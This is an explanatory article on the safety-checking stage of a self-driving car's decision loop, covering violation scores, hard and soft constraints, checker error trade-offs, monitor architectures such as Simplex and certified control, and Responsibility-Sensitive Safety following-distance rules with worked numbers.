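# Safety rules and ethical constraints in the check stage of a self-driving car's decision loop

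## What the check stage does in one cycle of the loop

In a self-driving car, a computer does the steering, accelerating and braking. It repeats a cycle, called the *decision loop*, many times a second. It senses the surroundings through cameras, radar and laser scanners, predicts where nearby people and vehicles will be over the next few seconds, plans a movement for the car, and acts by sending commands to the motor, brakes and steering. Many designs add a *check stage* between planning and acting, in which the computer evaluates each planned movement against a set of rules and accepts, rejects or ranks it. The hardware and software that do this are called the *checker*.

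The case for a separate check is that the *planner*, the component that proposes movements, is a complicated program. Many planners are now neural networks trained on recorded driving, and nobody can tell from their parameters what they will do on an unfamiliar street. A list of rules is shorter, and an engineer can inspect it line by line. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, the robotaxi company Waymo describes a separate onboard layer of this kind, which verifies the output of its generative driving model.

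Manufacturers design a self-driving car to operate only on certain roads, at certain speeds, and in certain weather and times of day. These conditions are the car's *operational design domain*, a term that the European Commission wrote into law for fully automated vehicles in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The checker depends on these limits as much as the planner does, because a rule written for dry asphalt overestimates how quickly the car can stop on ice.

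### One cycle at 15 m/s

In this example, a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and runs through the loop ten times a second, so it covers 1.5 m in each 100-millisecond cycle. A van has stopped in the car's lane, 45 m ahead of the front bumper. The lane to the left is empty.

The planner now proposes three trajectories. A *trajectory* is a planned sequence of positions and speeds over the next few seconds. *Real-time safety assessment of trajectories for autonomous driving* (Dinh, Romano and colleagues, 2021), which describes a prototype checker from the company IVEX, gives five seconds as a typical length. Suppose the checker has one rule, that the car must stay at least 3 m from anything standing in its path. The checker gives each trajectory a *violation score*, which is zero when the trajectory complies and grows as the breach gets worse. Here the score is the missing distance in metres,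 max(0, 3 − gap). A car that brakes steadily at a rate *a* from speed *v* needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so the checker can calculate each gap directly.

| Trajectory | Distance until the car stops | Gap to the van | Violation score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at once, at 3 m/s² | 37.5 m | 7.5 m | 0 | accept |
| Hold speed for one second, then brake at 4 m/s² | 15 + 28.1 = 43.1 m | 1.9 m | 1.1 m | reject |
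| Move to the left lane at 15 m/s | does not stop | van no longer in the path | 0 | accept |

Braking late would avoid the van but break the rule, so the checker removes that option. Braking at once and changing lanes both remain, and the choice between them depends on preferences, such as favoring progress over a smooth ride. If the lane change is chosen, the car completes only about the first 1.5 m of it before the next cycle begins with new sensor data. If a motorcycle has appeared in the left lane by then, the checker may reject the lane change it accepted a tenth of a second earlier.

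If no proposal passes, the car needs a *fallback manoeuvre*, a prepared action such as braking to a stop. In the IVEX design, a component called the decider takes an emergency trajectory from a stored library. The European regulation uses a related term, "minimal risk manoeuvre", for a manoeuvre that reduces risk in traffic by bringing the vehicle to a safe stop.

A fallback stays safe for only a limited time. If the prepared action is to brake at 6 m/s², the car needs 18.75 m to stop and another 3 m to satisfy the rule, 21.75 m in all. At 1.5 m per cycle, it can keep its speed for 15 more cycles, but after the sixteenth even the fallback breaks the rule. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), a paper on driving near hidden road users, describes a method in which the car acts on a new plan only if that plan leaves it a safe fallback at the next step. Otherwise, the car carries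 out the fallback it kept from the step before. The car then always has a safe option, provided it started in a safe state and its predictions cover everything the other road users could do.

All of this has to fit into the 100 milliseconds, along with sensing and planning. On one core of an automotive microcontroller, the IVEX checker assessed ten trajectories among five obstacles in under 40 milliseconds, and one five-second trajectory among 30 obstacles in about the same time. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner designed to run ten times per second that took a median of 28 milliseconds and a maximum of 104, which is over the limit. A designer therefore also has to decide what the car does when a result is late.

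### Physical, legal and ethical rules

The 3 m rule is a *physical safety* rule, meant to prevent collisions. To apply such rules, the checker needs positions, sizes and speeds, and an estimate of how hard the car can brake.

Checking a trajectory against *traffic law* requires facts that collision tests don't use. When a school bus stops with its red lights flashing, a driver in the United States generally has to stay stopped, even if the road beside the bus is clear. A trajectory past the bus can therefore pass every collision test and still be illegal. To detect the violation, the checker has to recognise the vehicle as a school bus, read the state of its lights and apply the local statute.

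An *ethical constraint* governs whose risk the car may raise, by how much and on what grounds. For example, the car may be passing between a van on its right and a cyclist in the lane to its left. Moving half a metre to the left makes its passengers safer if a van door opens, but puts the cyclist in more danger. Staying on course and moving left may both be legal and free of predicted collisions, and a rule based only on distances may accept both. A limit on the risk the car may impose on the cyclist can rule out the move to the left.

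*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) gives a reason to treat this as a separate kind of rule. In its experiments with a motion planner, the risk to other road users generally differed from the risk the car computed for itself, so a car that minimises its own risk does not automatically protect everyone else. An earlier design, *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), combines five principles: minimise overall risk, give priority to the worst-off, treat people equally, take account of responsibility, and keep risk below a maximum acceptable level. Its inputs are the probability and severity of harm to each person, which a car can estimate far less precisely than the distance to a van.

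### A heavy penalty is not a hard constraint

The computer can treat a violation score as a *hard constraint* or a *soft cost*. A hard constraint rules out any trajectory with a score above zero, whatever its other merits. A soft cost is a penalty that the computer adds to other costs, such as delay and discomfort. *ASTOR* (2026), a paper on optimisation in general, defines a hard constraint as a condition h(x) ≤ 0 that every feasible solution x must meet. A soft constraint has a violation function v(x) that is zero when x complies, and the computer minimises f(x) + w·v(x), where f is the base cost and w is a weight that the designer picks.

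With any finite weight w, a soft cost can still let the car break a rule if the wait is long enough and the breach small enough. Suppose the car can wait behind an obstruction for 25 seconds, at a penalty of 1 per second, or pass now at 0.8 m from a pedestrian, where the rule requires 1 m. With w = 100 per metre, the missing 0.2 m carries a penalty of 20. Waiting carries a penalty of 25, so the car passes. If the designer raises w to 1,000, the penalty for the same pass rises to 200 and the car waits. But the penalty for a pass at 0.98 m is only 20, so the car would take it. A hard constraint would forbid both passes, however long the wait.

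*AutoAgent0* (2026), a research system that adds a checker and a recovery planner to existing driving models, scores each trajectory between 0 and 1 and admits those that score at least 0.43. Part of the score is a weighted average of time to collision (a test for an impending crash), which counts for 5/12, progress, which counts for 5/12, and lane keeping, which counts for 2/12. With full marks for progress and lane keeping, a trajectory that failed the time-to-collision test because of a pedestrian could still score 7/12, or about 0.58, and be admitted. To prevent this, the system multiplies the whole score by zero when the failure involves a pedestrian. It has no such rule for other vehicles, so a trajectory that fails the test because of another car can still be admitted if it scores well enough on progress and lane keeping.

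The planner of Hajieghrary and colleagues keeps more of its rules soft. Only the limits on acceleration, steering and speed are hard. Collision avoidance carries the largest penalty, but the computer may relax it, and Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough benefit under a minor rule can outweigh a breach of a major one. Their penalty also grows with the square of the violation, so small breaches add very little. At a weight of 1,000, the 2 cm shortfall above would add a penalty of 0.4 instead of 20.

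The argument against penalties has an exception. If the penalty is proportional to the violation and its weight is above a certain finite threshold, the optimiser satisfies the constraint exactly whenever that is possible. This works when smaller breaches also bring smaller benefits, so that a steep enough penalty always exceeds the benefit. It fails in the pedestrian example, because a breach of 2 cm saves the full 25 seconds. The threshold also depends on the scene, so a weight fixed in advance may be too low for some scenes.

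Designers still use soft costs because sometimes no trajectory satisfies every hard constraint. If a child runs out 5 m ahead, every trajectory may break the distance rule, and a checker with only hard constraints would reject them all without ranking them. A violation score that includes impact speed would still rank an impact at 3 m/s as better than one at 12 m/s. A design with only hard constraints needs another way to rank the trajectories, or must build the ranking into its fallback.

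### False rejections and missed hazards

A checker can block a safe trajectory, which is a *false rejection*, or pass an unsafe one, which is a *missed hazard*. According to *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a study of monitors for object detectors, a missed error reduces safety, while a needless intervention reduces availability, the extent to which the system can do its job. On a busy road, a needless intervention can also reduce safety, because a car that brakes hard for no reason risks being hit from behind.

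Because the checker works from estimates, reducing one kind of error increases the other. Suppose the estimated gap to the van can be wrong by 2 m either way. The late-braking trajectory, with its estimated gap of 1.9 m, might end 3.9 m short of the van or just touch it. A 3 m threshold rejects the trajectory in both cases, and a 1.5 m threshold accepts it. Raising the threshold to 8 m for extra safety would reject even the trajectory that brakes at once and stops 7.5 m away.

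In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) counted missed hazards and false alarms for a version of the two-second following rule. They used 100 trajectories that an Nvidia driving model had produced in simulation, nine of which human annotators had judged unsafe. The rule raised an alarm whenever another road user was inside the area that the car could reach within two seconds, which at 15 m/s is a widening strip 30 m long. A checker that acted on these alarms would have missed five of the nine unsafe trajectories and rejected 33 of the 91 safe ones. Nine unsafe cases is a small sample, and the researchers meant the rule only as a simple point of comparison. Its poor results are understandable, because it ignores where the planned trajectory leads.

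In *AutoAgent0*, the verdicts controlled a simulated car, so a strict check could keep the car from finishing its route in time. On 34 routes with unusual hazards, the standard threshold of 0.43 led to two collisions and two timeouts. At 0.60 there was one collision and eight timeouts. At 0.84, where any single defect is enough for rejection, there were no collisions and 12 timeouts. A threshold near zero led to six collisions and four timeouts. These counts are small and noisy. Raising the threshold from 0.43 to 0.45 increased collisions from two to five, although a stricter check should not cause more collisions.

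Better information can reduce both errors. In a larger comparison from the same work, a driving model without a checker had 0.445 collisions per route and succeeded on 63.4% of routes. Adding only a checker cut collisions to 0.095 per route, but success fell to 60.0% because the car often had no alternative to braking. Giving the checker a more accurate picture of the scene, with fewer overlooked people and fewer phantom objects, cut collisions to 0.050 and raised success to 74.0%. Adding a recovery planner then raised success to 83.4%, but collisions rose to 0.145 because a car that sets off around an obstacle can hit things it would have avoided by staying still.

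Waiting for confirmation also makes alarms more reliable, but the monitor misses more faults. Yu and colleagues also tested a monitor for a related fault, a trajectory that contradicts the planner's written reasoning. When they required two alarms in a row, the share of alarms that were correct rose from 58% to 88%, while the share of faults that the monitor caught fell from 88% to 60%. A car moving at 15 m/s travels another 1.5 m during the second check.

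### Three questions for any design

Judging a check stage requires knowing what it tests, what it does when rules conflict or no rule applies, and what evidence shows that it works. The IVEX prototype illustrates possible answers.

The check stage tests each trajectory against safe-distance rules from the company Mobileye and some of IVEX's own rules. It assumes that other vehicles will behave as dangerously as possible within set limits on their speed, acceleration and braking. If no trajectory is safe enough, the car uses its emergency library. Before the car drives, IVEX uses a solver to find situations in which no action satisfies every rule, such as when one rule requires a change to the left lane and another a change to the right. Engineers then revise the rules.

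The solver generates the checker's rule-evaluating code directly from the formal rules, which guards against programming errors. The company also tested the checker in 24 simulated scenarios on a straight four-lane road, with the simulator supplying the exact position of every vehicle. The results support the claim that the checker is fast enough, but they do not show how it would perform with the imperfect measurements of a real car.

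## Choosing where the check sits and what it may trust

In the IVEX design that Dinh and colleagues describe, the checker lists the rules that each trajectory breaks, a risk analyser weighs the results, and the decider picks a trajectory, so the checker cannot stop the car by itself. In other designs, the checker can block the planner or hand the car to a different controller. Designers also disagree about where the checker should get its information about the road and who may overrule it.

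### Veto, switch or rank

In a *doer/checker* design, also known as commander-monitor, the planner finishes a trajectory and the checker accepts or vetoes it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version in which the checker examines the planner's intermediate results as well as its final output. It can approve the planner's commands, reject them or switch to a fallback channel. Such a checker only has to recognise a bad trajectory, which is easier than finding a good one. But the car depends on its fallback whenever the planner produces no acceptable trajectory.

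*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes the *Simplex* design, which runs two complete controllers. Engineers build the simple one with conservative methods that they can verify, while the complex one may contain neural networks. They work out the *recovery region*, the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the car safe. The complex controller drives inside this region, and the simple one takes over at the boundary. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, with a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

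In the van example, the fallback was to brake at 6 m/s² and stop 3 m short, which needed a gap of 21.75 m at 15 m/s. If the simple controller brakes in the same way, the recovery region at speed *v* contains every gap of at least v²/12 + 3 metres, so at 10 m/s a gap of 11.3 m is enough.

Nvidia's system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA also switches between two sets of driving software. Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, described it in a January 2026 talk transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026). A neural network called Alpamayo turns camera images into driving commands, and conventional software that engineers can trace step by step runs beside it. A "policy and safety evaluator" gives control to the conventional software when its confidence in the network is low. Engineers can calculate a Simplex boundary, which is a physical quantity, but confidence is harder to measure reliably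 because a network can be confident and wrong. Huang did not explain how the evaluator measures it. Nvidia classes the product as level 2 driver assistance, so a human driver still has to supervise.

Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, uses a *proposer-ranker* design, described in *AI Alignment* (Bagnell, 2024). Many times a second, the software proposes many trajectories, scores them and follows the best one. It proposes only trajectories that the truck can physically drive. Aurora enforces more complicated requirements in the ranking, through what Bagnell calls "invariants", such as staying on the roadway and not avoiding one collision by causing another. Many invariants cover rare events, such as a wrong-way driver on a motorway, for which recordings of good human driving may not exist.

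The rest of the ranking comes mainly from expert drivers' behaviour. In the maximum-entropy model that Bagnell names, the probability of a trajectory τ is proportional to e^R(τ), where R is its reward, so a trajectory whose reward is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as probable. Training adjusts R to make the experts' chosen trajectories as probable as possible. This learned reward is a soft cost with its sign reversed. Bagnell defines an invariant as a property that always holds, which would make it a hard constraint, but does not explain how the ranking guarantees it.

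Ranking many proposals also takes time. The IVEX checker's computing time grew linearly with the number of obstacles. With 30 obstacles, it took about 15 milliseconds to check a one-second trajectory, about 20 for a two-second trajectory and nearly 40 for a five-second one. In the test with ten trajectories, the checker assessed the same one ten times in a row. Checked one after another, ten five-second trajectories among 30 obstacles could take nearly 400 milliseconds, four times the length of a cycle. The measurements also leave out the time needed to receive and decode messages. A designer who wants to rank many long trajectories on such a chip would have to split the work across processors or discard distant obstacles first.

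### How retries weaken a checker

A planner that submits many trajectories also gives the checker more chances to make a mistake. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a checker that wrongly accepts an unsafe action with probability α. If every proposal is unsafe, the errors are independent and the planner tries *k* times, the chance that at least one passes is

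1 − (1 − α)^k.

If a checker wrongly passes each unsafe proposal with probability α, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* unsafe proposals passes is 1 − (1 − α)^*k*. With α = 5%, that chance is 40% after ten tries and 92% after 50. This can happen even if the planner isn't designed to fool the checker, as long as it retries until something passes. If the checker has overlooked a pedestrian, however, it may make the same mistake about every proposal, and retries then don't increase the risk. When nobody knows how the errors are related, the worst case is *k*α, up to a maximum of 1.

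Wan and colleagues' remedy is for the checker to calculate a set of permitted actions without relying on the planner's proposals. The relevant error is then the chance that this set contains *any* unsafe action. If that chance is at most ᾱ in a given cycle, no planner can carry out an unsafe proposal with a higher probability, however it makes its choice. Over a whole drive, the chance of breaking the safety requirement is at most

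Σ ᾱₜ + η,

where the sum runs over all cycles *t*, and η is the remaining risk in the engineers' advance analysis, including their analysis of the fallback. The bound stays the same if the manufacturer replaces the planner, so a new planner would not require a new safety argument.

But the sum grows quickly. At ten cycles a second, an hour contains 36,000 cycles, so a risk of one in a million per cycle would allow a total risk of up to 3.6% per hour, before adding η. Wan and colleagues show that if the check involves no randomness, all the statistical risk in the sum comes from estimating the state of the world, which for a car means perception.

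### When the checker shares the planner's blind spots

If the car's object detector misses a pedestrian, a checker that uses the detector's output treats the road as empty and accepts a trajectory through the pedestrian, even though every calculation is correct. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model". *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and vehicles, warns that a single sensing, modelling or timing failure can invalidate both the permission to move and the assumptions behind the fallback.

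The checker can have its own, simpler perception system that doesn't use machine learning, such as a radar that triggers emergency braking. Engineers can analyse such a system by conventional methods. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a related design, in which a perception path without AI is the fallback for the AI-based one.

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that emergency braking is enough. They cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at intersections. A simple system also tends to react late and brake hard. One that recognises danger earlier generally needs machine learning, which has the weakness the checker was supposed to guard against.

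The robotaxi company Zoox has an extra layer of collision checking that uses its own perception and algorithms to judge the main system's trajectory (Zoox, 2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that this layer can veto the trajectory. According to a Zoox job advertisement, *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, the layer's perception combines geometric algorithms with deep learning, so the checker still depends partly on machine learning.

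In its account of its safety methodology, Mobileye argues that there is a large benefit to separating perception into two systems, one that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and laser scanners. If the two fail independently, the chance that both miss an object is the chance that one misses it multiplied by the chance that the other does.

In a presentation on its website for investors, Mobileye applies similar reasoning to a design with three parts. A *primary* system makes a prediction, such as where the lane is. A *guardian* judges whether the prediction is valid, and if it is not, the car uses the prediction of a *fallback* system. Suppose each part fails with probability at most ε, independently of the others. The car can end up with a wrong prediction in three ways:

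- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts it.
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback is wrong too.
- The primary is right, but the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong.

Each case needs at least two failures, so the total probability is at most 3ε². With ε = 0.001, this bound is three in a million.

Bloomfield and Rushby call this kind of multiplication naive. Some scenes are hard for any system to interpret, so different systems may fail on them together. Confirming that failures are independent would take more testing than is feasible, much like confirming a very low accident rate through test driving alone. In their example, two systems each fail once in 10,000 demands, and multiplying those rates gives one joint failure in 100 million. But if one in ten of the first system's failures occurs in a scene where the second also fails, the joint rate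 is one in 100,000, which is a thousand times higher.

They compare several arrangements by asking whether engineers could *assure* the whole system, meaning use evidence and argument to justify strong confidence in its safety. In the table, an *action check* is conventional software that tests the planner's actions against a model of the surroundings.

| Guard | Source of its picture of the road | Can engineers assure the whole system? |
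|---|---|---|
| Action check | The planner's own model | No |
| Action check | A separate machine-learned model | No, because the guard's model may be the wrong one |
| Action check | One shared model, built from several different perception systems | Weakly |
| Simple backup, such as emergency braking | Its own perception, without machine learning | Yes, but its coverage and abrupt interventions need careful justification |
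| Action check and simple backup together | The shared model for the check, separate perception for the backup | Yes, with fewer abrupt interventions |

Bloomfield and Rushby favour the combination in the last row, which they compare to the layers of protection in a nuclear power station. The station's limitation system is designed to keep the plant within a safe range, so that the shutdown system seldom has to act. In a car, the planner might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The simple backup would detect only an obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. An intermediate check that also detected an obstruction could change lanes earlier.

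They also suggest matching the backup to narrow driving conditions, which they call *micro-ODDs*. In dense traffic, the backup might use radar with emergency braking. On a fast road, it could use cameras with conventional image processing to look further ahead and slow the car. A separate detector would choose the backup, and engineers would have to assure the detector too.

Based on the available descriptions, Zoox's layer resembles the second row unless engineers can assure its perception separately. It may still prevent many crashes, because it can catch an obstacle that the main system has missed. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that different systems working together are generally more reliable than one, but they object that nobody can show how much more reliable they are in a particular car.

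### Certified control

Jackson and colleagues propose a checker that neither relies on the planner's conclusions nor interprets the scene for itself. They want a monitor to have three properties:

- **Verifiable:** it is small and simple enough for engineers to prove that it works or test it exhaustively.
- **Tolerant:** it intervenes only when the proposed action is dangerous, so it makes few false rejections.
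- **Sensitive:** it keeps the car safe across a wide range of typical conditions, so it misses few hazards.

A monitor can be sensitive by never letting the car move, or tolerant by never intervening, but to be both it has to distinguish real obstacles from harmless ones. Jackson and colleagues argue that in a car this takes perception software too complex to verify, so a classic monitor, which interprets the sensor data itself, is unlikely to be sensitive, tolerant and verifiable at once.

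Snow makes it hard to choose when a monitor should brake. A laser scanner measures distance by timing reflections, and snowflakes reflect its beams. A monitor that brakes only when at least 10% of the measured points are dangerously close will miss a motorcycle that covers less than 10% of the view. A lower threshold would catch the motorcycle, but snow could then trigger the brakes on an empty road. Software that filters out the snow would help, but it would make the monitor much harder to verify.

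*Certified control* leaves the filtering to the planner and its perception software, which must then submit evidence that the action is safe:

1. The laser scanner attaches a digital signature to its readings, so that other software cannot alter or invent them.
2. The planner's software removes the snow and selects readings that show a clear path.
3. It sends the monitor a *certificate*, which contains the proposed action, the signed readings and, if necessary, an interpretation such as the distance to the nearest obstacle.
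4. The monitor tests whether the readings justify the action. If they do, it passes the action on, and otherwise it blocks the action or substitutes a safer one.

The monitor approves driving straight ahead only if every selected point is at least one stopping distance away and the points cover the full width and height of the path without large gaps. Each point shows that a laser beam travelled that far unobstructed. If the gaps are at most 20 cm wide and 30 cm high, any closer obstacle that exceeds both dimensions would have blocked at least one beam. If the planner left out the points from such an obstacle, the gap would be too large and the monitor would not approve the path.

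Jackson and colleagues tested the idea on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. The monitor accepted certificates with the confetti filtered out. When the researchers made the controller wrongly discard the points on the cables, the monitor detected the gap and blocked the action. The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its libraries. The researchers proved the monitor's code correct by hand and used an automated solver to check the geometric argument for up to 100 points.

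The proof covers only what the monitor measures, so a tall, very thin object can fit between the points it measures and go undetected. The monitor also cannot tell a paper bag from a rock of the same size. A fault in the planner's software can produce a poor certificate and stop the car on a clear road. A network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may not produce an explicit argument for the monitor to check.

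Wan and colleagues prove a general limit for cases like the bag and the rock. They define δ as the most that replacing the bag with a rock can change the probability of any result based on the sensor data. If the checker must let the car drive on with probability at least 1 − β when the object is a bag, it will also let the car drive on with probability at least 1 − β − δ when the object is a rock. If the sensors cannot distinguish the two objects, δ is zero, and a checker that lets the car drive over 90% of bags will also let it drive into 90% of rocks. The designer then needs a sensor that can tell the objects apart, because better rules cannot fix the problem.

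### Moving the safety rating to the checker

A small, verifiable checker also has a regulatory use. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, grades safety requirements by *Automotive Safety Integrity Level* (ASIL), from A to D (strictest). *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (Moller, Neher and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard presupposes traceable designs and deterministic behaviour, which learned planners often lack.

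*ASIL decomposition* divides a safety requirement among several components. In Moller and colleagues' design, a supervisor carries the safety rating and checks each trajectory before it reaches the brakes and steering, so the planner does not need a rating. The planner runs on a powerful computer with an ordinary operating system. The supervisor runs on a separate chip with a real-time operating system, which keeps its timing predictable and protects it from interference by the rest of the driving software.

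The supervisor first tests whether the car can physically follow the trajectory. It checks, for example, that the curvature never exceeds tan(θ)/L, where θ is the maximum steering angle and L is the distance between the front and rear axles. With θ = 35° and L = 2.8 m, the limit is 0.25 per metre, or a turning radius of 4 m. The supervisor also has a *time safeguard* that issues a negative verdict if no new trajectory arrives within a set time, since a plan that was safe when the planner made it can become dangerous as traffic moves.

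On the supervisor's chip, a check took 1.10 milliseconds on average and 1.20 at most. On a fast desktop processor, the average was 0.17 milliseconds, but the slowest check took 1.53. Moller and colleagues prefer the slower chip because its timing is more predictable.

These times are much shorter than those of the IVEX checker, but the prototype does much less. It has no collision test, so it could approve a trajectory that runs into a parked lorry. The researchers tested it on prerecorded trajectories, and it detected the delays they had inserted but had no fallback to trigger. The design also takes its list of surrounding objects from the planner's software. A collision test based on that list would inherit any perception errors, so the supervisor could not carry the rating for hazards that the list leaves out.

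### Who may overrule the checker

Wan and colleagues' guarantee requires a *no-bypass rule*. The car may carry out only the fallback or an action from the permitted set, and the planner must have no connection to the brakes, motor or steering except through the check. If high confidence in a plan let the planner override a rejection, the guarantee would no longer hold.

The fallback needs its own justification because it takes over when no proposal has passed. In *AutoAgent0*, the car brakes if it finds no admissible trajectory, and this braking is exempt from the threshold that other trajectories must meet. Hard braking is also risky, so Wan and colleagues require engineers to establish in advance when the fallback is safe.

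People can also intervene, as when the driver of a Mercedes-Benz CLA takes over. Zoox's remote staff never drive the vehicle, according to The Next Web. A remote worker who only suggests a route need not weaken the check, provided the checker still tests every resulting trajectory. If the worker could override a rejection, the safety argument would also have to cover the worker's mistakes and any delay or error in the video they see.

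### What Waymo and Aurora disclose

In December 2025, Waymo described a validation layer that is separate from the model that generates trajectories, but the company does not say how independent the layer's information is from that model's. Waymo's large foundation model produces both trajectories and "signals for trajectory validation", and the smaller model in the car has a similar structure. Waymo also says that explicit representations of objects and roads let the car check safety as it drives. If the validation layer relies on those representations alone, both the planner and the check could miss an object that is absent from them.

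Bagnell's account of Aurora includes examples of rules but no separate checker with a veto. The constraints are part of the process that proposes and ranks trajectories.

Neither company gives a full list of rules or says how often its checks wrongly accept or reject a trajectory. Neither account explains whether the check has its own sensors, what the vehicle does when every proposal fails, or who can overrule a rejection. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether Waymo's layer belongs in the first or last row of Bloomfield and Rushby's comparison.

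## Writing a physical safety rule together with its fallback

In the van example, the checker enforced a gap of 3 m. That test alone would accept a car 4 m behind the van and still travelling at 15 m/s, although the car would hit the van in about a quarter of a second and no brakes could prevent it. A planner may also propose a five-second trajectory that is free of collisions but leaves the car in this position, and a checker that checks only those five seconds will accept it.

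A physical safety rule therefore needs a fallback manoeuvre as well as a test, and passing the test must mean that the fallback will work. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026), which applies such rules to air taxis, describes each rule as a condition paired with a *proper response*. If the condition holds, carrying out the response keeps the vehicle safe.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the general requirement in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of how cars prepare for unexpected events. A set *S* of safe states is *control-invariant* if, for every state *x* in *S*, the car has at least one available control input *u* that keeps the next state *f*(*x*, *u*) in *S*. The recovery region of a Simplex design is such a set. Its size depends on the fallback. On ice, where braking may reach only 2 m/s², the car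 in the van example needs a gap of 59.25 m at 15 m/s instead of 21.75 m.

### Deriving the following distance

The best-known rules of this kind belong to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye introduced in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They base the rules on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The rules forbid a car from hitting another from behind, cutting in recklessly or insisting on right of way. They also require it to be careful where visibility is poor and to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

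To avoid hitting the car in front, a car has to keep enough distance for the worst case that its driver should reasonably expect. In that case the front car brakes hard, while the rear car responds late and may even be accelerating when the braking starts. The distance follows in four steps:

1. The rear car travels at speed *v_r* and has a response time of *ρ* seconds. If it accelerates at the highest rate the rule allows, *a*, it covers v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² in that time and reaches a speed of v_r + a·ρ.
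2. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b_min*, and needs at most (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) to stop.
3. The front car starts at speed *v_f* and brakes at a rate of at most *b_max*, so it covers at least v_f²/(2·b_max).
4. The gap between the cars has to make up the difference.

The minimum safe distance is therefore

d = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)).

Here b_min is the weakest braking the rear car may use in its response, and b_max is the strongest braking expected from the car in front. The max(0, …) gives zero when the front car is so much faster that the difference is negative.

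Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 m while accelerating to 21.5 m/s, then 57.8 m while braking. The front car stops in 25 m, so the required distance is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 m. At that distance the bumpers would just touch, so a designer has to add a margin to leave a gap at standstill.

The derivation compares only the two cars' stopping positions. That is enough when b_min is smaller than b_max, as the proof assumes, because the gap is then smallest at either the start or the end. If the rear car brakes harder than the front car, they can collide while both are still moving. Suppose the front car travels at 16 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², while the rear car travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s² without delay. The rear car stops in 25 m and the front car in 32 m, so the formula requires no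 gap. But the rear car gains 2 m on the front car before their speeds match after one second, so the cars collide if they start less than 2 m apart.

*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a method for generating dangerous test scenarios, uses a variant of the formula with a second term, the squared difference in speed divided by twice the difference in braking. For these two cars, the second term is 4²/(2·4) = 2 m, which is the missing distance. The case is realistic, since Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves expect self-driving cars to brake better than human drivers.

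### The proper response

When the gap falls below *d*, RSS classifies the situation as dangerous and restricts how both cars may move. For the first ρ seconds, the rear car may do anything except accelerate faster than *a*. After that it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stationary car may not set off while the gap is too small. The front car must not brake harder than b_max.

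Researchers have since checked versions of the safety proof by computer, but the argument is short. A parked car has not hit anyone from behind, and it may set off only when the gap is safe. Before a collision can happen, the gap must become unsafe. At that moment, the distance is still just long enough for the proper response to prevent a collision. The response ends with a safe gap or a stationary car, so the same argument applies again.

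RSS has similar formulas for other directions. When two cars approach each other head-on, both have to stop, so the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances. With the parameters above and both cars travelling at 20 m/s, each needs 68.2 m, for a total of 136.3 m. The safe sideways distance leaves room for both cars to drift towards each other during the response time and then straighten up. A situation is dangerous only if the lengthwise and sideways distances are both too short, so a car may overtake another in the next lane. The response depends on which distance became too short last. A car that closed up from behind has to brake, and a car that drifted sideways has to stop drifting.

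The checker can work out the response to each nearby car separately. Each response to a car ahead puts an upper limit on acceleration, and the lowest limit satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions to make this possible. If a car also had a duty to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, that duty could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front. Conflicts do arise at junctions, where routes with different shapes cross, and RSS needs further definitions there based on right of way.

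### How much the parameters decide

Small changes in the assumptions greatly change the required distance. In the table, both cars travel at 20 m/s, with a = 3 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The last column shows how many 5-metre cars could pass a point in one lane if every driver kept exactly this distance.

| Response time ρ | Own braking b_min | Required distance | Time gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
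| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 23.9 m | 1.2 s | about 2,490 |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 43.2 m | 2.2 s | about 1,500 |
| 1.0 s | 4 m/s² | 62.6 m | 3.1 s | about 1,060 |

An optimistic value makes the rule less safe but leaves the proof unchanged. Suppose the checker assumes b_min = 6 m/s² and allows a gap of 23.9 m, but the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². In the worst case, the car hits the stationary car in front at 12.4 m/s (45 km/h), even though the checker's calculations were correct and the trajectory satisfied the rule.

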